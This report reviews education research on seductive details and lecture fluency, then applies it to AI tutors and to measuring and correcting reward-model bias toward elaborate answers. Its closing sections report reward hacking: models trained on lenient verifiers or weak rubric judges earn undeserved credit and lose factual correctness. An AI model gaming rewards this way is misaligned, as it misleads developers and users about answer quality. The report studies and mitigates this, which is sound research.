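A good tutor leaves the learner able to do something new, such as adding the whole numbers from 1 to 200 without help. Ratings seldom measure this, because raters usually give them right after reading the explanation. Education researchers often ask students how much they liked a lesson or felt they learned from it, and then test them. Most of these experiments used human teachers or written texts, but they show how far a learner's opinion of a lesson can differ from its effect.

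### Interesting material that teaches nothing

A *seductive detail* is interesting material in a lesson that is irrelevant to what the lesson is meant to teach. In a lesson on adding the numbers from 1 to 100, it could be the story that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss astonished his teacher by finding the answer as a boy. The story may hold a learner's attention, but it doesn't explain why the numbers form fifty pairs, each adding up to 101.

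*Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) describes an early experiment in which Garner and colleagues gave people a passage with or without seductive details and asked them for the important information. Of those who read the passage without the details, 93% reported all the main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read it with them. But the passage with the details was nearly 40% longer, so some readers may have missed main ideas simply because they had more to read.

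Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*, explain three ways in which seductive details could interfere with learning. They can distract learners, who then put less effort into the rest of the text. They can separate two steps that the learner has to connect. They can also mislead learners about the subject, so that learners organize what they read around the wrong idea. All three put extra demands on working memory, which can hold only a few pieces of information at once.

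In their experiment, 195 students in Germany read a 461-word text about how coral reefs form. One group read only this text. A second group read it with five paragraphs about the uses and benefits of corals mixed in. A third group saw those paragraphs in gray boxes and was told that the boxes covered a separate topic. A fourth group saw the same boxes and was also told that they were irrelevant to the test. The test measured memory for the text and transfer, the ability to use it to answer new questions, such as why corals need to settle in well-lit water.

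| Version of the text | Interest (8–56) | Memory (0–31) | Transfer (0–6) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text only | 37.9 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 160 s |
| Details mixed in | 42.5 | 12.8 | 1.8 | 251 s |
| Details in boxes, labeled as a separate topic | 41.7 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 235 s |
| Details in boxes, labeled as separate and irrelevant | 41.7 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 223 s |

Mixing in the details made the text more interesting but lowered transfer by more than a third, or 0.74 standard deviations. The differences in memory could be due to chance. Students who were more interested tended to score higher, but the researchers estimated that the added interest raised transfer by only about 0.15 standard deviations. A developer who chose between the versions by their interest ratings would have picked the one that taught the least.

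The results suggest that distraction is not the whole explanation. Students who read only the main text would have needed 64 to 97 seconds to read the extra 185 to 280 words at the same speed. Students who saw the details mixed in took 91 seconds longer, so they probably did not rush the main text much. Labeling the boxes as a separate topic also brought transfer back to its original level, although students reported reading most of what was in them.

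Other evidence suggests that attention does matter. *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt* (Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel, 2023), an experiment with 247 participants, had a different result, according to Wesenberg and colleagues. Telling learners that the details were irrelevant protected their learning, but telling them to treat the details separately did not. The details were pictures with captions, which already look separate from a text, so the second instruction may have added little.

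### How large is the effect?

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that seductive details reduce learning on average. Tislar and Steelman report the results of the first, by Rey (2012). Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* covers the second, by Sundararajan and Adesope (2020), and Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details* gives its overall result. The third is *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, presented at a conference in April 2026.

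| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rey (2012) | 39 studies | 0.30 for memory, 0.48 for transfer |
| Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) | 58 studies, over 7,500 students | 0.33 overall |
| *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026) | 50 studies, 177 results | 0.16 overall |

Researchers write the last two results as g = −0.33 (2020) and g = −0.16 (2026), where g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, seductive details would lower scores by an average of about 5 points by the 2020 estimate and 2.4 points by the 2026 one. If scores follow a bell curve, an average learner who gets the details would do better than 37% of those who don't by the 2020 estimate, or 44% by the 2026 one, compared with 50% if the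 details had no effect.

The estimates may differ partly because the researchers counted results differently. The 2026 analysis used about 3.5 results per study, while the 2020 analysis used little more than one. So a study that found a large loss on one test and almost none on two others contributes all three results to the 2026 average. The 2026 analysis also accounts for how results from the same study tend to be similar.

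Small experiments could also have inflated the earlier estimates. An experiment needs roughly 16/g² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size g, which is about 150 people per group for an effect of 0.33 and 625 for one of 0.16. Wesenberg and colleagues had about 50 per group. In an experiment of that size, a difference usually has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the experiment will miss most ordinary effects and overestimate many of those it detects. If striking results are also easier to publish, the average in the literature will be too high. The 2026 analysis found that effect size varied with sample size, but its summary does not give the direction.

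Individual studies conflict as much as this would suggest. Of Rey's 39 studies, 11 supported the effect, 15 did not and 13 had mixed results. Tislar and Steelman tested 132 undergraduates, using details matched for length and reading level. The details reduced learning only when the lesson began with a list of learning objectives, the opposite of what they expected. That pattern may not be reliable, because each of the six groups had only about 22 students.

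It is also unclear which kind of learning suffers most. Rey found a larger loss for transfer than for memory, while the 2026 analysis found the largest loss for comprehension and the smallest for transfer. In the 2020 analysis, the few studies that measured only transfer favored lessons with seductive details, though that result could be due to chance.

Most of the lessons in the 2020 analysis lasted only 6 to 12 minutes, much less than an ordinary class, according to Washington State University. This limits the results less when they are applied to chatbots, whose answers often take only a few minutes to read. The experiments also measured learning but not emotion. A joke in a mathematics lesson might calm an anxious student enough to keep going, which a test ten minutes later would not show.

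### Does needless formalism do similar harm?

Unlike a seductive detail, needless formalism usually concerns the subject of the lesson, and few learners find it entertaining. For example, the argument in the elaborate answer to the sum from 1 to 100 depends on the difference operators but not on the story about Gauss.

Formalism may be less harmful in one respect because it is dull. Tislar and Steelman describe experiments by Mayer and colleagues that compared interesting details with uninteresting ones of about the same length. Both groups of learners remembered the lesson equally well, but those who read the interesting details did worse on transfer tests. Irrelevant material therefore seems to do more damage when it attracts attention, and a dull digression is less likely to attract it.

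On the other hand, a learner cannot skip a step in the argument the way they can skip a story. The labels that worked in the experiment on coral reefs would not help much, because in an explanation built on difference operators, the formalism is not a separate topic that can be put in a box. A tutor could box the formalism only if it had already given the plain explanation.

Cognitive load theory, which many of these researchers use, helps compare the two answers by separating the effort a subject requires (intrinsic load) from the effort a poor presentation adds (extraneous load). To follow the plain answer, a learner has to keep in mind how the numbers pair up, what each pair adds up to and how many pairs there are. To follow the elaborate answer, the learner has to keep in mind a function f, a second function Δf made from it, the fact that Δf(k) equals k, the cancellation of the middle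 terms and the reason the result uses f(101) and not f(100).

Most of the second list is extraneous load for someone who only wants to understand the sum, but it is intrinsic load in a lesson on difference operators, because those items are what the lesson teaches.

Evidence about extraneous load is inconsistent. The 2026 meta-analysis identified it as the main route by which seductive details reduce learning. But Wesenberg and colleagues found almost identical ratings of extraneous load with and without the details (18.1 and 18.2 on a scale from 5 to 35), even though transfer fell sharply. Learners may not notice when material that is pleasant to read hinders their learning. They seem more likely to notice the difficulty that formalism adds, since participants in the jargon experiments usually found the technical versions harder to understand.

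### What helps beginners can hinder advanced learners

Beginners usually learn more from studying a worked example, which shows every step, than from trying to solve the problem alone. As they gain knowledge, the advantage shrinks and can turn into a disadvantage. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Slava Kalyuga, a leading researcher on it, argues that advanced learners waste effort matching the written steps to those already in their long-term memory.

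The effect suggests that formalism is worthwhile for students who already know the method. A beginner has to grasp several unfamiliar ideas to understand a "telescoping sum", but a student who has used the method many times sees it as a single idea and may follow an answer that names it more quickly than a description of fifty pairs. Training a tutor always to give the plainest answer would therefore make it less helpful to this student.

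This is an inference, because experiments on expertise reversal usually vary how much guidance learners get, not how formal it is. Guidance and formality can have opposite effects on a beginner. Writing out a missing step should help and introducing a new concept may get in the way, though both make an answer longer. Many of the experiments also rely on learners' own ratings of mental effort, and differences in motivation may explain some of the results.

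Knowledge of the subject may also protect learners from seductive details. In online mathematics lessons, novices did worse with seductive graphics than with instructional or decorative ones, while advanced students did not. Sundararajan (2018), in *Seductive Details*, gave 169 people lessons with none, a quarter, half or all of a set of seductive details. Those with more prior knowledge learned more, whatever share of the details they saw, but this doesn't show that knowledge protected them, because people who know more about a subject tend to score higher anyway.

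### Lessons that feel effective

Experiments on lecturers come closer to isolating the effect of polish, because they change the delivery and keep the content the same. In *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning* (Witherby and Carpenter, 2022), 112 students watched a 22-minute online lecture on signal detection theory, which deals with problems such as how a radar operator tells an aircraft from noise. The lecture had two versions with the same slides and script. In one, the instructor spoke smoothly and confidently. In the other, she paused awkwardly, often said "um" and stumbled over some words.

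Students then predicted their test scores, rated the lecture and answered 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had heard the smooth version thought they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective, but their test scores were no better. Witherby and Carpenter had expected the halting version to reduce learning, because students watching at home can easily stop paying attention. In a second experiment, they also varied the picture quality, which affected neither the ratings nor the scores.

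Most earlier experiments had found the same pattern in laboratories and classrooms, across several topics and instructors. Students also rated a lecturer with a foreign accent as less effective, although they learned just as much. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) is an exception, because it found that delivery can affect learning too.

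A smooth lecture is easier to follow, whereas the jargon in a sophisticated one usually makes it harder. These experiments therefore show that students can mistake ease for learning, and a chatbot could exploit that mistake with a very plain answer as well as a technical one.

#### When students prefer the lesson that teaches less

In the lecture experiments, polish raised ratings without changing how much students learned. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared polished lectures with active learning, in which students work on problems during class, in introductory physics courses at Harvard. Students gave higher ratings to the method that taught them less. The study included almost 150 students over two semesters, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

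According to the Harvard Gazette's *Lessons in learning*, students had ordinary classes for 11 weeks before researchers randomly divided them into two groups for the experiment. One group attended a lecture on static equilibrium (the forces on objects at rest) while the other worked on problems about it. The groups swapped methods for the next class, on fluids.

*Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, the researchers' article in TheScienceBreaker, describes how they kept the two classes similar. Both groups had the same handout of about six problems, each of which took about ten minutes. In the active class, students worked on the problem in small groups for five minutes, then the instructor explained the solution for five. In the lecture, the instructor spent all ten minutes explaining the same solution clearly and smoothly.

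After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture" and took a 12-question test. They scored higher after the active class but felt they had learned more from the lecture. The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result.

A learner who reads a chatbot's complete solution is in much the same position as the students at the lecture. A tutor that first asked the learner to try pairing 1 with 100 might teach more but get a lower rating. In interviews, some Harvard students said the active class felt disjointed, and they worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. But the lecture taught less because students did not attempt the problems, not because its explanations were too elaborate, so the experiment provides little evidence about jargon or formalism.

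The researchers expect their conclusions to hold for other subjects and less well-prepared students, as The Teaching Professor reports. Evidence from other courses is mixed:

- *Less felt learning.* In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This is an association, and the classes may have differed in other ways.
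- *More felt learning.* Medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt that they learned more from active sessions than from lectures. They had all finished a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own learning.
- *More knowledge, no better ratings.* Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Students who took part in an experiment and analyzed their own data showed more knowledge and confidence than students who received ready-made data, but they were no more satisfied.

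Experience with a method can also change students' opinions of it. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall course evaluations rose in the Harvard courses that switched to active learning. Chatbot users usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they can find out whether it helped.

### Correct but long answers in a calculus course

Studies of AI tutors show how teachers and students react to extra detail. For *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026) built a tutor for a large calculus course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They trained a small open model on students' questions from the course forum and the teaching staff's replies. Five calculus instructors then evaluated its answers to 150 questions.

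The instructors judged 75.3% of the answers fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. But they rated only 33.3% clear and focused, and 43.3% verbose but still on topic.

In one example, a student comparing two series asked whether they could study the limit of b/a instead of a/b. The instructor replied in one sentence that they could, but that it made no difference. The tutor also said yes, then added a rule about reciprocals, a discussion of cases where the limit is zero or infinite, and a conclusion that repeated the answer. The student hadn't asked for these additions, though a student who was unsure about those cases might want them.

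Some of the tutor's verbosity was a side effect of an attempt to help students, and none of it came from ratings. The forum replies were often short, so the researchers added intermediate reasoning to the training examples to keep the model from learning to be too brief.

Instructors who marked the same answers agreed on correctness 92% of the time. They agreed on relevance, which included verbosity, only 62% of the time, the lowest rate for any quality they rated. Part of the gap is because relevance had four options and correctness had three. But the instructors also explained that the same extra detail could be helpful or distracting, depending on the question. OpenAI's o4-mini, which the researchers tried as an LLM judge, was fairly dependable on correctness but much less so on relevance and completeness. It would be difficult to train a tutor to avoid needless detail using labels from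 either source.

#### What the instructor deleted

The team put the tutor on the course forum in fall 2025 and added separate instructions for different types of question during the semester. The course instructor reviewed every answer, usually within a day. By late November, students had asked 569 questions. The instructor approved 26.3% of the answers unchanged, added a comment to 27.6%, edited 1.4% and deleted 44.7%.

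Answers were deleted more often because they were too complex, or because they addressed a different question from the one the student meant to ask, than because they contained factual errors. An automatic check of the mathematics would have passed many of these technically correct answers.

Students were more positive. Of 105 who had used the forum for questions about the course, 72.4% agreed that the tutor's answers were helpful. But the survey asked about the tutor in general, and many students valued having the instructor check its work, so the result doesn't show that they liked the answers the instructor deleted. Among students who wrote comments, about a third preferred detailed steps and about a third preferred brief hints. This split would fit the expertise reversal effect if weaker students wanted the steps and stronger ones wanted the hints, but it could also be a matter of taste.

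### Correct methods that students reject

A more advanced method can also put learners off. Feng, Tian and Zhao (*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, 2026) designed a mathematics tutor for Chinese students preparing for the *Zhongkao*, the exam taken at the end of junior high school. They tested an early version with five students. One lost confidence in the tutor when it used the cotangent, a trigonometric function, in a problem about the projection of a cube. Another rejected a solution that used vectors, then accepted the tutor's replacement, which used junior-high methods.

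The same thing happened in a later trial with 12 students, who used the tutor at home for 12 days. One noticed that a solution relied on high-school mathematics. "After I saw that I had not learned it, I stopped reading," she said.

These students may have been right to object. A correct solution can lose marks in the exam if it uses a method from outside the syllabus, so they needed a method they could write down themselves. Like code reviewers, they would have to work with the result, whereas a paid rater might take the cotangent as a sign of expertise. However, the evidence comes from only three students, and the study did not compare ratings of the advanced and simpler solutions.

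Some of the early solutions also looked thorough but explained little. They listed many steps without saying why the most important one was worth trying. Feng and colleagues changed the format to explain what each step does, why it is justified and what it makes possible next. This makes the solutions longer, but the additions answer questions a learner is likely to have.

The students seldom checked whether they had understood. They asked a follow-up question after only 12 of 140 solutions, and when the tutor offered a similar practice problem, they started it in 4 of 93 cases. In interviews, they said they didn't have time because they still had homework to finish. If the tutor had asked for a rating at that point, most students would have given it without trying the method on a new problem.

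### Ratings without test scores

Teachers may not prefer a chatbot's answers, even when they are fluent. In *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?*, Alsayyad and Kadhem (2025) showed about 30 mathematics teachers, graduate students and people in related fields two answers to each of 16 real student questions. Alsayyad and Kadhem wrote one answer and GPT-4o wrote the other. Respondents, who were not told which was which, favored the human answer on 12 questions and the AI answer on one. On the other three, the vote was tied or "equal" was the most common choice.

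The comparison has several weaknesses. The human answer was always labeled A, so its position may have helped it. Alsayyad and Kadhem also sent the questionnaire to friends, who may have recognized their style. GPT-4o is now an old model. The result also can't show which answers would have taught a student more, because the respondents already knew the mathematics.

None of these three studies tested what students learned from the AI's answers, so they cannot show whether students learn more from higher-rated answers. Barghorn and colleagues point out that most mathematics benchmarks focus more on correctness than on teaching. They also cite an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana that was effective on a large scale. But evidence that a tutor works does not show which style of explanation works best, or whether students would rate that style highest.

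Direct evidence about apparent sophistication in tutoring is very scarce. The experiments on seductive details added entertaining digressions, those on lecturers changed the delivery, and the one at Harvard changed what students did in class. None compared plain and needlessly formal versions of the same correct explanation.

An experiment could do this with both beginners and advanced students, ask each of them to rate the explanation, and test them on new problems a week later. If needless formalism reduced learning only as much as seductive details did in the 2026 meta-analysis, the researchers would need about 625 beginners and 625 advanced students for each version to measure the effect in both groups. That is far more students than any of these classroom studies had, but a small number for a company with millions of users.

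## How can the preference be measured and reduced?

The four answers to the sum from 1 to 100 can serve as a template for testing raters and reward models. For each test problem, someone writes a plain right answer, an elaborate right one, a plain wrong one and an elaborate wrong one. The choices raters and models make between these answers show separately how much correctness and elaboration influence them.

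### A test with four answers

Each question should include a description of who is asking, because an answer that is needlessly elaborate for a school pupil may suit a student of difference operators. The two wrong answers should contain the same error, as the two that give 4,950 do. Otherwise one error may be easier to spot than the other.

The plain and elaborate versions should also be about equally long. Cruz and Lombrozo did this in some of their materials by replacing plain words with jargon instead of adding jargon to them. Where the lengths can't match, as with much code, the tester can add a third version, a plain answer padded to the length of the elaborate one, to measure how much of the effect comes from length alone.

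Experts should then confirm, before anyone rates the answers, that the ones meant to be correct are correct, that the wrong ones contain only the planned error, and that the elaboration gives the stated reader nothing useful.

Raters see two answers at a time in random order. Each rater sees a problem only once, because someone who has already read a convincing argument for 5,050 no longer has to judge the next pair on that problem by appearance. An LLM judge should compare every pair in both orders. A typical reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't affect the scores.

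A simple model of the results gives each answer a score:

r = a × correct + b × elaborate

"Correct" and "elaborate" are each 1 or 0. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that the first is preferred. In the table, the value of being right, a, is fixed at 1, and the bonus for elaboration, b, takes two values.

| Comparison | b = 0.4 | b = 1.2 |
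|---|---|---|
| Plain right beats plain wrong | 73% | 73% |
| Elaborate right beats elaborate wrong | 73% | 73% |
| Elaborate right beats plain right | 60% | 77% |
| Elaborate wrong beats plain wrong | 60% | 77% |
| Plain right beats elaborate wrong | 65% | 45% |
| Elaborate right beats plain wrong | 80% | 90% |

With b = 0.4, the rater likes elaboration but still usually picks the plain right answer over the elaborate wrong one. With b = 1.2, elaboration counts for more than correctness, and the rater picks the elaborate wrong answer 55% of the time.

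The tester should report each comparison separately, because an average can hide this difference. Across the four comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, the rater picks the right one 73% of the time with a bonus of b = 0.4 and 70% with b = 1.2. The larger bonus makes the rater choose wrongly in many more cases where the wrong answer is elaborate, but it helps when the right answer is elaborate.

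The formula assumes that elaboration adds the same amount to right and wrong answers. If elaboration also hides errors, raters will find it harder to tell right from wrong when both answers are elaborate. Suppose they pick the right answer 73% of the time when both are plain but only 60% of the time when both are elaborate. Elaboration has then cut the value of being right from 1 point to about 0.4. Raters could have this fault even if they didn't prefer elaborate answers.

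### How many problems the test needs

A rate of 55% is hard to tell from an even split. The usual calculation for the number of pairs is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive in either direction to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%. The 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%.

With 100 pairs, one kind of answer has to be chosen at least 61 times before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This would happen about four times in five if the true rate were 65%, but only about one time in seven if it were 55%. In the example, 100 pairs would therefore probably be enough to show that the rater with b = 0.4 favors the plain right answer over the elaborate wrong one. Showing that the rater with b = 1.2 favors the elaborate wrong one would take about 780 pairs.

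People's dislike of jargon was strong enough for Bharadwaj and colleagues to detect with about 100 pairs. The majority chose jargon in only 20.9% of them. Detecting a preference as slight as the 54.4% in the training data would take about 1,000 pairs.

These numbers count distinct problems. Extra votes on the same pair make its verdict more reliable, but they can't show whether the result holds for other problems. A tester who wants separate conclusions about mathematics, programming and science needs about 780 problems in each subject.

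Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per judgment and collected three judgments for each pair, so 100 pairs cost $300. At that rate, 780 pairs would cost $2,340 for one comparison and about $14,000 for all six, before the recruitment website's fees. The experts would have to check 3,120 answers, which would probably cost more. Scoring those answers with a reward model costs very little, so a developer who has paid for the checking once can repeat the test on every new reward model.

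### Asking raters to use the explanation

One remedy is to have raters test their understanding before they judge an explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo had 1,026 people rate explanations, answer a question about each phenomenon and then rate the same explanations again. For the link between scented candles and cancer, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The answer was in the complete explanation but not in the circular one. Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the question, which was long enough for many of them to notice that a circular explanation had not helped them answer it.

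Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points on the 7-point scale before the question and by about 0.55 points afterward. For complete explanations, the effect of jargon showed no clear change.

In another experiment, 512 people wrote their own explanations before rating the originals again. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5, because people became less satisfied with the circular explanations that contained jargon and slightly more satisfied with the plain ones. The 374 participants who made a serious attempt at all their explanations used jargon in only 22.3% of those they wrote after reading it, apparently because most could not use the terms or did not need them.

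Both tasks removed roughly half of the advantage, a large effect for such a small change in procedure. But neither experiment had a group that rated the explanations twice without a task in between, so a second look may account for part of the change. Participants also rated how satisfying circular explanations were instead of choosing between right and wrong answers, and a rater who can use an explanation may still miss an error in it.

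Follow-up questions take raters more time. Judging by what Cruz and Lombrozo paid, they expected two explanations to take six minutes with follow-up questions, compared with four in a similar experiment without the questions. A developer could reserve the questions for answers that few raters can check. If the answers explain how to add the numbers from 1 to 100, for example, raters might have to use each answer's method to add the numbers from 1 to 200. Most of them couldn't do this with an answer that only mentions "the telescoping property."

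### Specialist raters with written rules

Experts may not need such exercises, because they are more likely to notice a gap on their own. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia collected partly from specialists. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a degree in a relevant subject, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. At least three people judged each comparison.

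The raters also had written rules for placing each answer on a five-point complexity scale, from "basic", which a young child could understand, to "expert", which takes something like postgraduate training. This rating normally had no direct effect on which answer won. Raters were to mark an answer down for clarity if it was much more technical than the question called for. They were to mark it down for correctness and completeness if it used only basic concepts when the person had asked for a PhD-level answer. When two answers seemed tied, raters were to slightly prefer the shorter one.

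Under these rules, a rater should mark down an answer for using difference operators if an ordinary adult asked for the sum from 1 to 100, but not if a mathematics student asked for that method. This is better than a rule against jargon because the penalty depends on the reader. However, the rules still let raters choose by the level of complexity they prefer when two answers are tied on everything else.

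Wang and colleagues did not compare raters who had the rules with raters who did not, so it is unclear how much the rules changed the ratings. Raters gave a short reason for each choice. In science and mathematics, 62.4% of the reasons contained words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", and 10.7% contained words related to complexity, such as "simple" or "depth". The second count doesn't show whether raters wanted more complexity or less. Agreement between raters was high (a weighted kappa of 0.89), but the team had already removed outlying ratings and the comparisons with the most disagreement.

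Written rules for raters can also encourage models to add material. The team asked people rating code to check whether it had enough comments, and 38.0% of the reasons they gave for their choices mentioned length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general questions. The comments may well have been useful, but a model trained on these choices could learn to add them everywhere.

### Retraining the reward model

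A developer who already has a biased reward model can train it further on pairs that penalize the bias, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call counterfactual data augmentation. They took comparisons in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add jargon to the losing answer. Training on these pairs taught the reward model to score the original winner above the jargon-filled answer. The researchers also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data varied.

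| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed, so the fix did little visible harm elsewhere. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for lists and agreement to overcorrection. The original reward models favored lists about as much as people did and agreement somewhat less, so there was no excess preference to remove.

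The extra training clearly reduced miscalibration for jargon, which had been above 50%. But it was still above 33% afterward, higher than if the model had picked the plain version every time.

How the researchers built the pairs may explain some of the remaining error. Jargon appeared only in answers that had already lost, so the new data had no example of a question that needed it. The four-answer test suggests a more balanced mixture. The plain right answer would beat the elaborate right one when the question came from a beginner, and either would beat both wrong ones, while the technical answer could win when the question came from an expert. Nobody seems to have tried this mixture, and it would cost more because experts would have to confirm which answers were right.

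### Removing a direction from the scores

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They work on h, the list of numbers from which a reward model computes an answer's score. To find the part of h that tracks length, the researchers average the lists for long right answers and subtract the average for short right answers to the same questions. Rescaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction, p. They then replace h with

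h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h is found by multiplying the matching numbers in p and h and adding the results, and it measures how far h extends along p. The strength α is usually 1, which completely removes the part of h that lies along p.

A real list has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let h = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8), and let the score be the first number plus half the second, or 2.5. Suppose padding the answer moves h one unit along p, to (2.6, 1.8), which raises the score to 3.5. For the unpadded answer, p · h is 2, so the correction gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The correction moves the padded answer to the same point, so both answers now score 0.5.

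The correction can also reduce the reward for being right. Suppose that being right adds 1 to the first number, and so 1 point to the score. Because part of that change lies along p, being right adds only 0.4 points after the correction. Fein and colleagues had a similar problem with sycophancy. They could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm.

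The method worked well for length. In the older DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. One of the newer models had penalized long correct answers, and the method raised its correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, so it can correct a bias in either direction. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of five points or more, so a small loss is possible.

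The right strength varies by model. When the researchers used the method to make scores for stated confidence match correctness, full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A developer would have to tune the strength, α, on checked answers, which adds work to a method that otherwise requires little.

Fein and colleagues did not try to remove a preference for jargon or formalism. Pairs of answers that differ only in jargon would supply a direction in the same way, but jargon might be harder to separate from correctness than length is, because technical terms often carry information that makes an answer correct. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a developer who rents an LLM judge from another company usually can't use it.

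### Rewarding simplicity after correctness

For tasks with checkable answers, tests and proof checkers avoid the rater's weaknesses, but they have to be strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes experiments in which models with 4 billion parameters learned to explain the decisions of rules written as code. The researchers trained the models with rewards from deliberately flawed verifiers, while an exact verifier recorded the true score. Training with one lenient verifier produced a lower true score than training with exact rewards in every repeat of the experiment, and another verifier did more damage.

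Even an exact checker doesn't reward a model for being brief. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model that wrote it was trained with rewards for correctness, and the proof has 4,357 lines and about 16 times as many characters as the version in ordinary language.

They trained a separate model to shorten such proofs. If Lean accepted the new proof and it was no longer than the old one, the reward was

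(old length − new length) / old length

Otherwise the reward was zero. A proof cut from 1,000 tokens to 400 would earn 0.6, and an invalid proof of 10 tokens would earn nothing. Brevity can't make up for an error under this rule, but it could if a length penalty were subtracted from a reward model's score.

With repeated attempts, the system shortened proofs by an average of 87% on one set of problems and 57% on a harder one. This took a lot of computation, since the researchers sampled more than 2,400 candidate versions of each proof over eight rounds. After shortening, 28% of the proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast in Lean, and a model trained on the short versions did about 2% better on one benchmark than a model trained on the long ones.

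Length is a crude measure of simplicity. A proof can become shorter by calling a powerful automatic procedure that doesn't help a reader see why the theorem is true. Gu and colleagues point out that their method works with any measure a program can compute, but nobody has a formula for how easily a beginner will follow a proof.

Programs pose another problem, because tests can miss errors. Kadam compared ways of improving AI-written code with the same number of model calls. Simply asking a model for high-quality code left complexity almost unchanged. Generating 4, 8 or 16 programs and picking one with the help of a static analyzer generally worked at least as well as using the calls for planning, self-correction or review by a second model. But with two of the models, generating more programs made the chosen ones fail hidden tests more often. The review also found cases in which models trained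 on a single automatic quality signal learned to write trivial code. A developer who selects the simplest program that passes should therefore first make sure that the tests are thorough.

### Rubrics that name the reader

Most explanations have no test suite, so a developer can instead give an LLM judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each question. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. For a 12-year-old's question about the sum from 1 to 100, the rubric could require the result 5,050, a reason why there are 50 pairs, and only methods the child has seen. It could also require that the answer use no more mathematics than the question needs.

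Several rubrics for grading explanations already name a reader:

- *Beginners in programming.* *Narrowing the Gap* (2025) grades explanations of programming errors on eight yes-or-no criteria. "Novice Appropriate" covers jargon and assumed knowledge, and correctness is a separate criterion.
- *A particular user.* *LikeBench* (2025) marks an assistant down for needless simplification as well as needless complexity, given what the user knows.
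- *Two audiences.* *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (2025) gives its LLM judges separate principles for each audience.

A judge should check directly whether an explanation suits its reader, because a text with short words can still skip a step that a child needs. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 wrote explanations for elementary school, high school and graduate readers, and automatic measures of complexity differed between the three levels. The paper warns that such differences don't show that an explanation suits its intended reader.

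#### What happens when models train on rubrics

A rubric that works for grading may fail as a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. One LLM judge supplied the rewards, and three stronger judges, used only for evaluation, checked its scores.

When the training judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini), the model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. Of the criteria this judge newly marked as satisfied in medicine, all three stronger judges rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. A common mistake of the training judge was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them.

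A better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the share at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend, but it did not solve the problem. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

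The rubrics seem to be part of the cause. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or material it should avoid or to checking that claims were true. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria that ask for content and one that forbids unnecessary material, all with equal weight. A concise answer that meets five content criteria and has no unnecessary material scores 6 out of 10. A longer answer that meets three more content criteria but includes unnecessary material scores 8, even if the reader needed none of the additions. The concise answer would score higher only if the criterion against unnecessary material had more than three times the weight of each other criterion.

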